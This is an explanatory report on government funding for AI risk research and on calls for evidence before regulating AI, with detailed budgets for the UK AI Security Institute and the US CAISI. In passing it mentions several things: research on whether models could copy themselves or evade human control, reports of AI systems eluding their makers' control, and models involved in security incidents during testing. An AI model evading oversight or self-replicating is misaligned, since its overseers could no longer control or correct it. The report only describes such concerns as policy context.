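# Public funding of AI risk science and the call for evidence before regulation

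## Evidence-first AI policy and what counts as public money for risk science

Evidence-first policy is the view that binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) should wait for evidence of the risks they address, or should follow that evidence closely. Supporters argue that a legislature working from conjecture will probably target the wrong harms, and that rules are hard to reverse once companies and agencies have adapted to them. The evidence they want comes from AI risk science, which is research that measures, explains or reduces severe harms from AI, such as large cyberattacks, help with building biological weapons, or systems escaping their operators' control. Governments fund part of that research. Some also say they need more evidence before they legislate, and their budgets are one indication of how much they have done to get it.

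The definition is deliberately loose because people use the idea in a strict and a mild form, both of which depend on research. Under the strict form, a government passes no binding rule until researchers have demonstrated the danger. Under the mild form, it can pass a modest rule now, such as a duty to report accidents, and tighten it as findings come in.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

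That review is a product of the call for evidence. At the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks. Seventy-five experts contributed to the first installment, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which in many cases gave no confident view because scientists had not reached a consensus. It also left policymakers to judge how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves. Test results alone cannot settle that question, because two ministers can agree on all of them and still disagree about whether they justify a law.

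Part of the difficulty is specific to AI. Developers replace their models so often that a finding about one model may be out of date before a parliament has debated it. For the worst harms, the only evidence that would convince everyone is the harm itself, such as a chemical attack carried out with a chatbot's help. To identify such risks before the harm occurs, researchers rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations provide early but indirect evidence. A legislator cannot infer from a model's score on a set of chemistry questions how many more poisonings to expect.

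Funding matters to the dilemma because research can shorten the wait for evidence. The sooner good findings arrive, the less a government risks by waiting for them, and the less likely it is to write a misdirected rule if it does act. Supporters of early regulation and supporters of delay therefore both have reason to want the research. But some questions, such as how people's behavior changes over years of using AI systems, will take years to answer regardless of the budget.

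### Why some of the evidence needs public money

AI companies do a good deal of risk research, and charitable foundations fund more. The case for public money depends on what these sources are badly placed to supply.

Access is the most obvious gap. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, control who may examine a model before release or with its safeguards switched off, and they can refuse a university laboratory's request. Governments have more leverage, though in the United States they still mostly rely on voluntary cooperation. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before its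 release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An agency can do little with a month of access if it lacks the staff and computers to use it, and those cost money whether or not the companies cooperate.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold some results. A finding that a model gives novices real help with dangerous chemistry could delay a launch, put off customers or prompt regulation the company wants to avoid. Even a well-intentioned company captures only a small share of the benefit of publishing such a finding, since its rivals and the public get the rest. Economists expect private firms to underspend on this kind of knowledge. Frontier developers do publish safety tests, some of them unflattering, but they choose which tests to run and when to release the results.

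Sharing a test widely can also make it less reliable. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from the company Scale AI and the US government's AI testing center. The questions concern procedures with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, with the best at roughly 67 percent. The models also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well without the underlying ability. Fenkell has an interest in this conclusion because Scale's business is building tests. The technical point is still sound, and it makes testing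 a recurring expense, because someone must write new questions whenever the old ones leak.

Weapons are the hardest case to leave to the private sector. Much of the knowledge needed to turn a textbook account of a weapon into a working one is classified. A company's chemists may not know which missing step matters most, and if they did, they could not lawfully publish a test containing it. Officials with security clearances can write questions about such steps and grade the answers. According to Fenkell, the government contributed expertise across different kinds of risk to the DualChem project and chose chemistry as the subject.

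Taxpayers don't have to fund everything. A law could require developers to pay for outside audits and publish the results, which would yield evidence at little public expense. DualChem came out of a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a US federal laboratory may provide a partner with staff and facilities but not cash. In that case, the public paid mostly for people who knew what to ask. This need is narrower than "AI safety funding" suggests, but a government can't meet it without a standing team.

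### The British and American institutes

Britain's team is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after their release, advises ministers and allied governments, and looks for ways to reduce the risks it finds. Its more than 100 technical staff study subjects including cyberattacks, the strength of companies' safeguards, and whether a model could copy itself or evade human control. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, to mark its focus on the most capable models, and turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" on February 14, 2025, saying the name should reflect the institute's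 concern with security risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. The government added that the institute would not deal with freedom of speech.

The Biden administration announced the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*. Lutnick said the change would help the department evaluate AI systems and find vulnerabilities in them, and complained in a statement quoted by CIO Dive that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center was to be industry's main government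 contact for testing and joint research. It would also sign voluntary agreements with developers and help companies develop voluntary standards, according to SSTI, which follows US science and technology policy.

How much changed in 2025 beyond the institute's name is open to interpretation. MacKenzie's article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The institute kept its testing and its agreements with developers. But it dropped the word "safety" from its name, and Lutnick's complaint about regulation signaled a different attitude to the tests' purpose.

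The third name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered that the term "Artificial Intelligence" be replaced with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports the White House's reasoning that the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapid advance. The center's new name was in use by October 12, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The timing and wording suggest that the order prompted the name change. The center's subject stayed the same, because the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing US law calls artificial intelligence.

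The order does not apply to statutes, so laws keep the old vocabulary while agencies adopt the new one, and NIST's news list uses both "CAISI" and the longer name. This makes the funding harder to track. Here, "CAISI" refers to the center in all three periods, except where the name itself matters.

### From promise to payment

In the United States, public funding goes through several stages before it is spent, and the amount can shrink at each one. An official may first pledge money, but a pledge has no legal force. The president then sends Congress a budget request, which Congress may ignore whether it proposes an increase or a cut. The cuts to NIST's budget that worried observers in 2025, for example, were proposals.

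Congress funds programs in two steps, which press reports often confuse. An authorization is a law that permits a program to exist and may suggest a sum for it. An appropriation is a law that provides the money for a given fiscal year, which in the US ends on September 30 of the year it is named for. An agency can spend only what has been appropriated, and that can be far less than the amount authorized, as it was for several science agencies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

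In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if both chambers passed the bill and the president signed it, CAISI would gain only a firmer legal footing and a suggested sum. Separate appropriations committees would still have to provide the money.

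Spending comes later still, because an agency first obligates money by hiring someone or signing a contract or grant, then pays it out as the work proceeds. A three-year grant may therefore draw on one year's appropriation but be paid out over three years. Money for a small body such as CAISI is harder to trace because it comes from NIST's much larger account. Congress sometimes specifies an amount for the center. When it does not, NIST's managers decide, and the amount may never appear in a law.

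In Britain, the Treasury, which is the finance ministry, holds a spending review every few years and sets limits for each department several years ahead. The review of June 2025 fixed departments' day-to-day budgets up to March 2029 and their investment budgets up to March 2030. Each department then divides its allotment among its programs. Parliament votes on the money annually, for a fiscal year that runs from April to March, but a government with a majority in the House of Commons can expect to get what it asks for. A spending-review figure is therefore a much firmer commitment than an American authorization. Funding for any single institute is less certain, because the commitment covers the whole department and ministers can move money within it. Each department reports its actual spending in its annual accounts, which don't always have a separate line for each body.

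A fair comparison of the two countries uses money at similar stages, either a British department's allocation and an American appropriation, or actual spending in both. Comparing a British allocation with an American authorization would overstate American funding.

### What to count

There remains the question of which money is for AI risk science in the first place. Governments seldom use that label, and their officials have every incentive to draw the boundary generously. Three nested categories make the choice visible:

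- **Category A** is the institutes' own budgets: UK AISI, CAISI and their counterparts in other countries.
- **Category B** is everything in A, plus public grants for AI risk research by universities, nonprofits and other outside groups.
- **Category C** is everything in B, plus wider public work on trustworthy AI, technical standards and defense testing.

Category B comes closest to the definition of AI risk science. Category A is easier to verify, but it leaves out countries that fund research through grants without having an institute. It can also show a cut when staff and their funding have only moved to another office. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, two former officials said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Category A would show such a cut if their salaries ever moved to that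 office's budget.

Category C has the least clear boundary. In July 2026 NIST launched a program to test and compare AI models. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). Most of that phase tests how well the models perform. Some of the methods may carry over to the study of dangerous capabilities, so the program belongs in C, but it would be a stretch to put it in B. Money for applying AI to science, such as the Energy Department's Genesis Mission awards, falls outside all three categories. So do company and charitable funds, even when a public body helps to direct them. UK AISI's priority access to public supercomputers doesn't count in category A, because other researchers use the same machines.

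The British figures show how much the total depends on the category used. UK AISI gives its funding as £66 million a year, which is category A. It also advertises more than £15 million in grants, without tying that sum to a single year. If the grants are additional public money spread evenly over three years, category B is about £71 million a year, or 8 percent more than A. If they are additional but all paid in one year, B is about £81 million for that year. If the institute pays the grants out of its own budget, B equals A, and adding the grants to the budget would count the same money twice. If the Ministry of Defence also spent a hypothetical £100 million a year on testing AI equipment, category C would be at least £166 million. Britain could then report more than twice as much public money as under A without funding any more research on severe risk.

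## What governments and their advisers have said about evidence and research funding

People who call for more evidence on AI risk differ greatly in their power to pay for it. A British prime minister with a parliamentary majority can create a research body and fund it within months. An American president can give an agency new work, but only Congress can provide new money. Individual senators need their colleagues' votes, British select committees can only recommend spending, and academics have no public money to offer.

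### Governments

British ministers argued early for gathering evidence before regulating. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a UK government white paper of March 29, 2023, recognized a need "to build a stronger evidence base before making decisions on statutory interventions". In it, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that the government did not intend to legislate at first because acting too early might burden businesses unduly. The white paper cited a review by Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, who had warned that rushed regulation could stifle innovation. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles voluntarily. Ministers expected to add a legal duty later, unless monitoring showed that it was unnecessary.

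Much of the evidence they had in mind was about the rules, such as whether regulators applied the principles consistently and whether businesses found them workable. A central team would also track risks across the economy, including unlikely but extreme ones. Donelan's foreword listed £900 million for computing power, £117 million for doctoral places and £110 million for a technology fund, with none of it earmarked for research on severe risks.

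On October 26, 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" AI, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). Instead, the government would learn to test AI models itself. He said it had already invested £100 million in a taskforce, and he announced the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI. He argued that companies should not be left "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

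Sunak was offering £100 million for research in place of law for the time being. He led a majority government, so he could keep the promise. The institute's budget would show how much of the money it received and when. In the same speech he announced another £100 million for using AI to develop medical treatments, and said the government was spending almost £1 billion on a new supercomputer.

In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to the consultation on its white paper, ministers accepted that every country would need legislation "once understanding of risk has matured". They said they would legislate when they were "confident that it is the right thing to do". That test depends on ministers' confidence, so a researcher could not know in advance which result would meet it. The document also set out a case for future binding requirements on the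 few companies developing the most capable general-purpose systems.

It also came with "over £100 million", of which £80 million was for nine research hubs applying AI to subjects from mathematics to healthcare. Regulators were to get £10 million to build their technical skills, and £9 million would go to a partnership with the United States on responsible AI. The total was not a second investment in safety. Even on a generous reading, only about a fifth of the money had to do with risk, and probably very little of it with severe risks.

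Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but the bill was repeatedly delayed. In October 2025 a witness told a parliamentary committee that ministers were rumored to have postponed the consultation on the bill until the new year. The witness also said that the government meant the bill to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's" (UK Parliament website). By January 8, 2026, the parliamentary session was nearing its end with no sign of a bill, and a speaker in the House of Lords complained that ministers had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

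Ministers' reasons for waiting then changed. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to a committee chair on September 23 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's conference soon afterwards, he was blunter and declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centers to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain mostly risks a civil lawsuit. Neither argument applies to a model that a company trains abroad and sells in Britain.

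Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, gave another reason on November 30, 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he told the Liaison Committee, the group of committee chairs that questions prime ministers, that countries should agree on international principles before passing further national legislation. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit, though he acknowledged governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. He has set no timetable for a British bill.

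Sunak had held back because the risks were poorly understood, but Burnham described them as pressing. He warned in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI systems come closer to building their successors without human control. UK AISI had briefed him, and he asked it to publish its letter. The institute's staff wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). After this warning from the body it had set up to supply evidence, the government proposed a diplomatic compact. Two of the compact's four aims would produce evidence: developers would report incidents and disclose what they know about risks, and independent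 experts would check their work.

Burnham's office pointed to £500 million in the latest Budget, on top of £200 million in the last spending review. The £500 million covers frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Only the testing is clearly AI risk science, and the office did not say how much of the money would go to it.

The Trump administration has objected to AI regulation mainly as a brake on American competitiveness, and has said much less than British ministers about waiting for evidence. It still asked for a good deal of research. The White House released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, a month after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CAISI to run unclassified evaluations of American and foreign models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s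 AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, summarizes what the plan added to the center's work:

- CAISI should lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and new kinds of security vulnerability.
- With the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, it should give priority to interpretability (how AI systems work), control (keeping them under human control) and robustness (withstanding attacks).
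- With NIST, the NSF and the Energy Department, it should build up a national network for evaluating AI.
- With various security agencies, it should gather intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects, help protect critical infrastructure and write standards for high-security data centers.
- With NIST, it should strengthen the government's ability to respond to AI incidents.

Under the plan, CAISI and other agencies were also to recruit leading AI researchers. The research program is broad, and its interpretability and control items are closer to basic safety science than anything Lutnick had assigned. But it came with no money for the center. In the same briefing, committee staff gave figures for other work in line with the plan: up to $100 million from the NSF for remotely operated laboratories, and $75 million for open AI models for science, to which the chipmaker Nvidia is adding $77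 million.

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Under such a pact the companies pay for the evidence and decide what to look for, the arrangement Sunak had objected to. Trump has also asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham asked the same assembly for global standards.

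California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, in part because he said it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for certain catastrophic harms. Newsom also objected that it selected models by cost and computing power, when a smaller specialized model might prove just as dangerous. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

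Newsom therefore rejected the strict form of evidence-first policy. He promised no research money when he vetoed the bill. For evidence, he pointed to risk analyses that state agencies were already doing and to the work of the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor), whose federal budget he did not control. He could have proposed state research funding for the legislature to approve, but he asked outside experts for advice instead.

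### Legislators

Four US senators proposed the largest sum. Chuck Schumer (then the majority leader), Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and advocates in 2023. In May 2024 they published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Senate AI roadmap, and urged Congress to raise non-defense spending on AI to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible.

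The $32 billion figure was older than the senators' roadmap and had little to do with safety. It came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that in 2021 proposed doubling non-defense AI research spending each year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. The commission's main worry was competition with China. The senators' list of things to fund included semiconductor research, shared computing for universities and repairs to NIST's buildings, along with AI testing at NIST and the US AI Safety Institute. They set no separate figure for the institute. The $32 billion was therefore mostly for things other than risk research.

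The four senators also left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. Among other things, they asked for a framework for deciding when the government should require a model to be evaluated before release, which is itself a question for risk research. Schumer controlled the Senate's agenda, but the funding needed an appropriation passed by both chambers and signed by the president.

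The House addressed some of the same issues but did not propose a total spending figure. In December 2024, a bipartisan task force led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu published 89 recommendations, including better AI evaluations. Earlier that year, the House science committee had approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which, like Obernolte's 2026 bill, would have authorized a center much like CAISI without funding it.

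In Britain, by contrast, legislators have mostly pressed ministers to stop waiting and regulate AI. Lord Holmes, opening a Lords debate in June 2026, called for an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach", Westminster Brief reported. On September 14 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, asked for a dedicated AI bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wants the law to ban the most dangerous uses and put heavier duties on riskier systems, with a single regulator to enforce it. Its inquiry lasted 14 months and took evidence from ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions.

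The Joint Committee on Human Rights bases its case for a wide-ranging AI bill largely on harms that are already visible: sexualized deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner profiling that affects ethnic minorities most, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. More research on bioweapons or loss of control would do little to strengthen or weaken that case. The committee's summary of its findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), also notes that developers deal with UK AISI voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power, which a bigger budget would not change. Business Quarter reported that the government's response of November 20 stressed the role of existing regulators.

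A second committee addressed the severe risks two days before that response. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, warned that the most capable models are "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, identifies ten gaps in the law, four of which concern the supply of evidence: the government cannot compel access to models, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, and developers have no duty to provide safety evidence before release or to report incidents afterwards. These MPs see legislation partly as a way to get evidence. Neither committee can fund anything, and ministers may reject their recommendations.

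### Academics

The experts Newsom turned to after his veto reached a similar view. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group that wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. The report argued for evidence-based policy but defined evidence broadly, to include simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as well as harms that have already happened. In one of its examples, tobacco companies knew a good deal about the dangers of smoking and kept it from the public, so a government that relied on published evidence was bound to act late.

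The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of AI incidents, and that there be legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Running these measures costs a government money, but the group asked mainly for information that companies already hold or could produce, and much less for public research grants.

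That summer, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora, Chayes et al., 2025), a policy article in *Science*, argued more generally that evidence should shape policy and that policy should in turn speed up the production of evidence. It suggested that governments could encourage companies to evaluate models before release, require them to disclose more about how they manage risks, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers from retaliation. Its 20 authors included Chayes, Li and Cuéllar, as well as Rishi Bommasani, who had been a lead writer of the California report, so the two works are better read as one school of thought than as independent support for each other.

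Under a strict evidence-first policy, a government may wait indefinitely to regulate if companies hold the evidence it needs and have no duty to share it. The proposed disclosure rule, though modest, would solve this problem by requiring them to share it. It would also move much of the cost from taxpayers to developers, although an agency that receives hundreds of safety reports would still need people able to read them critically. The rule's main weakness is that a company that expects bad results to bring stricter rules has a reason to test less, or to test only where it expects to do well, unless the law specifies the tests or lets outsiders run them.

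Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton University, had made a more explicit case for research funding in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*. They predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They know that many researchers expect much faster and more dangerous change. A policy that suits one forecast can do damage under the other. For example, confining powerful models to a few closely watched companies might be wise if superintelligence is near, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that otherwise it would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

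They don't think anyone can settle the matter by estimating the probability of catastrophe, since no good basis for such estimates exists. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and, meanwhile, to favor measures that make society more resilient whichever forecast turns out to be right. These measures include more funding for research on AI's risks and benefits, and some regulation, because researchers cannot study AI in use unless companies and institutions report what happens.

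They don't propose a specific amount of funding, and they care at least as much about how it is spent. They think funders of safety research focus on what models can do and neglect how people use them. Very little is known, for instance, about how criminals and hostile states use AI. A government could therefore double its evaluation budget and still leave what they consider the most useful questions unanswered. They also want funding for reviews that combine existing evidence and for joint studies by researchers who disagree.

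Someone who expects sudden, severe dangers can fairly reply that a study of how criminals use today's models reveals little about an unreleased model, whereas capability tests give at least some warning. The two kinds of research answer different questions, so the dispute is largely about how to divide a budget. Still, two people who both call for "more evidence" may be asking for quite different spending.

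The sums below are those that each speaker announced or proposed alongside the demand, whether or not anyone later paid them.

| Speaker | Demand | Sum promised |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, March 2023 | A stronger evidence base before statutory rules | None earmarked for severe risks |
| Sunak, October 2023 | Government testing of AI before legislation | £100 million for the taskforce |
| UK government, February 2024 | Legislation once understanding of risk has matured | Over £100 million, including £80 million for general AI research |
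| Newsom, September 2024 | Rules based on empirical analysis of AI's direction | None |
| White House, AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Evaluations and safety research by CAISI and other agencies | None for CAISI |
| Trump, September 2026 | Self-policing by companies | None |
| Burnham, November 2026 | International principles before a national law | £500 million, shared with cyber defense |
| Senate AI working group, May 2024 | More federal AI research, including safety testing | $32 billion a year proposed, for all non-defense AI work |
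| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | An AI bill and a single regulator | None; no power to fund |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | Action on ten legal gaps, including access to models | None; no power to fund |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | More research on how people use AI, and mandatory reporting | None; no power to fund |
| California expert group, June 2025 | Disclosure, outside testing and incident reports | None; no power to fund |
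| Bommasani and colleagues, July 2025 | Policies that make companies produce and share evidence | None; no power to fund |

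## The budget of the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI's budget for the fiscal year 2026-27 is £60 million. The £66 million a year usually quoted was its original budget for 2025-26. Another quoted figure, £240 million, is correct but covers four years from April 2026, at £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million but gave no timetable for paying it.

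### The first £100 million

Ministers gave the Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million in 2023. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding statement for the taskforce's successor, the UK government promised to maintain the 2024-25 level of funding until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

That promise is hard to check. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute until July 2026, gives no figure for it for 2024-25 in its research budget tables. The institute had existed since November 2023, but DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a revised budget sent to Parliament in February 2026, says that it "was established at the start of 2025-26" and so had no research spending the year before. The department probably gave the institute a separate line in its accounts in April 2025, and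 the earlier money must have come from under some other heading.

In October 2023, Sunak said he had already invested £100 million in the taskforce, but it was only six months old, so he must have meant that the government had committed the money. If the £100 million was spent evenly over the two fiscal years to March 2025, the budget was £50 million a year, and the £66 million for 2025-26 was an increase of about a third. But a body that starts without staff usually spends slowly at first, so the institute may have spent £34 million in the first year and £66 million in the second. DSIT called the 2025-26 budget "continued investment", which fits the second possibility slightly better.

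### From £66 million to £60 million

When Peter Kyle renamed the institute and narrowed its remit in February 2025, he said its work "won't change", according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. His written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), also covered a new team to study criminal misuse of AI.

DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million in research allocations published on April 4, seven weeks after the renaming. There is no sign that the narrower remit reduced its funding, but a modest change in either direction cannot be ruled out without a figure for the previous year.

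The reduction came with the spending review that June. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute would receive £240 million out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's program for AI-led growth. In plans published on October 30, DSIT (2025) divided the £240 million into four annual payments of £60 million, running to 2029-30, compared with an existing annual budget of £66 million. DSIT wrote in a footnote that the money would "maintain current operations", without explaining how the same operations would cost £6 million less a year.

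A flat budget also loses value each year. If prices rise by 2 percent annually, £60 million in 2029-30 will be worth about £56.5 million in 2026-27 prices.

DSIT had raised the institute's 2025-26 budget to £69 million, which made the subsequent drop steeper. In a memorandum to Parliament on May 27, DSIT (2026) recorded a fall of £9 million, or 13 percent, "in line with the Spending Review settlement". The department's total research budget grew by 3.5 percent over the same period, to about £14.1 billion. No other body named in its research table had a larger percentage cut. The next largest was 10 percent, for the Met Office, the national weather service, mainly because of the timing of payments and loan repayments related to its supercomputer. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, gained almost 20 percent.

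The cut to the institute's budget was small in cash terms, and on its own it is weak evidence of what ministers thought of the work. But ministers were postponing their AI bill at the time, and they planned no budget growth for the body that was supposed to improve their understanding of the risks.

These figures are budgets, and DSIT warned that final spending might differ. The department could move money into the institute as well as out of it, as the extra £3 million in 2025-26 shows.

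The institute's plan covers four years because DSIT counts research and development as capital spending, and the spending review set capital budgets a year further ahead than day-to-day budgets. Much of what the institute pays its researchers therefore probably counts as capital spending, which lets it plan further ahead than an ordinary policy team can.

### After the change of prime minister

Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT in July 2026. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on July 22, UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In the House of Lords, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, "an eternity in AI", and asked whether the institute could keep its momentum. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, the minister Ruth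 Anderson confirmed the move and the £9.22 billion budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, but gave no figure for UK AISI.

The £60 million may not appear in the Cabinet Office's accounts for some time. When responsibility for government cybersecurity moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025, the budget did not follow until the supplementary estimate the next February. If officials follow the same timetable, UK AISI's budget will formally transfer in early 2027.

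Three months after the reorganization, the finance minister, John Healey, announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, October 24, 2026). If all of it arrives by March 2030, the institute's four-year total will rise from £240 million to £360 million. Spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, the money would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. If it were spread over only the first two of those years, the budget would be £120 million in each of them and £60 million in the third.

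Since the spending review, models developed by OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported growing pressure on governments to regulate. The Treasury thus found the extra money after the risk had become more visible, although research is most useful to a cautious government before then.

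The £120 million was also only about a sixth of the Budget's funding for AI safety and British technology firms, which *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put at more than £700 million. Healey gave more, £165 million, to a biosecurity initiative that includes a £100 million laboratory for detecting biological threats with AI. If the £500 million that Burnham's office cited in November includes Healey's £120 million, the institute is getting 24 percent of it.

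| Fiscal year | UK AISI's budget | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2023-24 and 2024-25 | £100 million for the taskforce | Announced in 2023; no annual figures in DSIT's research tables |
| 2025-26 | £66 million, later £69 million | Original and revised budgets |
| 2026-27 | £60 million | Budget presented to Parliament |
| 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £60 million a year | Plan, before the extra £120 million |
| Not specified | £120 million | Announced in October 2026 |

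A comparison in the American press supports the lower annual figure. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story on CAISI published by PBS News, put the US center's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Hürriyet Daily News converted £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times the US budget, and £66 million is about $89 million, or nearly nine times. The Associated Press's ratio therefore matches the current budget and leaves out the promised increase. If UK AISI's budget reaches £100 million a year and CAISI's stays at $10 million, the British budget will be about 13 times as large.

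### Staff, computers and grants

DSIT's research tables give the AI Security Institute a single line, so they do not show how it divides its money among pay, computing, contracts and grants. The institute has at least 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams whose size is not given on its website. It describes itself as a startup inside government, and some of its senior people came from companies whose models it now tests, including its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

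Ordinary civil service salaries would not attract many such people, so UK AISI adds a "technical talent allowance". In 2025 its advertisements for research posts offered total pay of roughly £65,000 to £145,000, and at the top of that range the allowance was larger than the salary. This is competitive with British universities and many technology firms, though frontier developers pay their senior researchers far more. The institute can also offer things that other employers cannot, including work on several companies' unreleased models and direct access to ministers.

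If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum of £145,000, their pay would total £14.5 million, or 24 percent of the £60 million budget. Pension contributions and payroll tax might bring the cost to about £20 million, or about £30 million for 150 technical staff. Even on these generous assumptions about pay, a large part of the budget must go to other employees, contractors, computing and grants.

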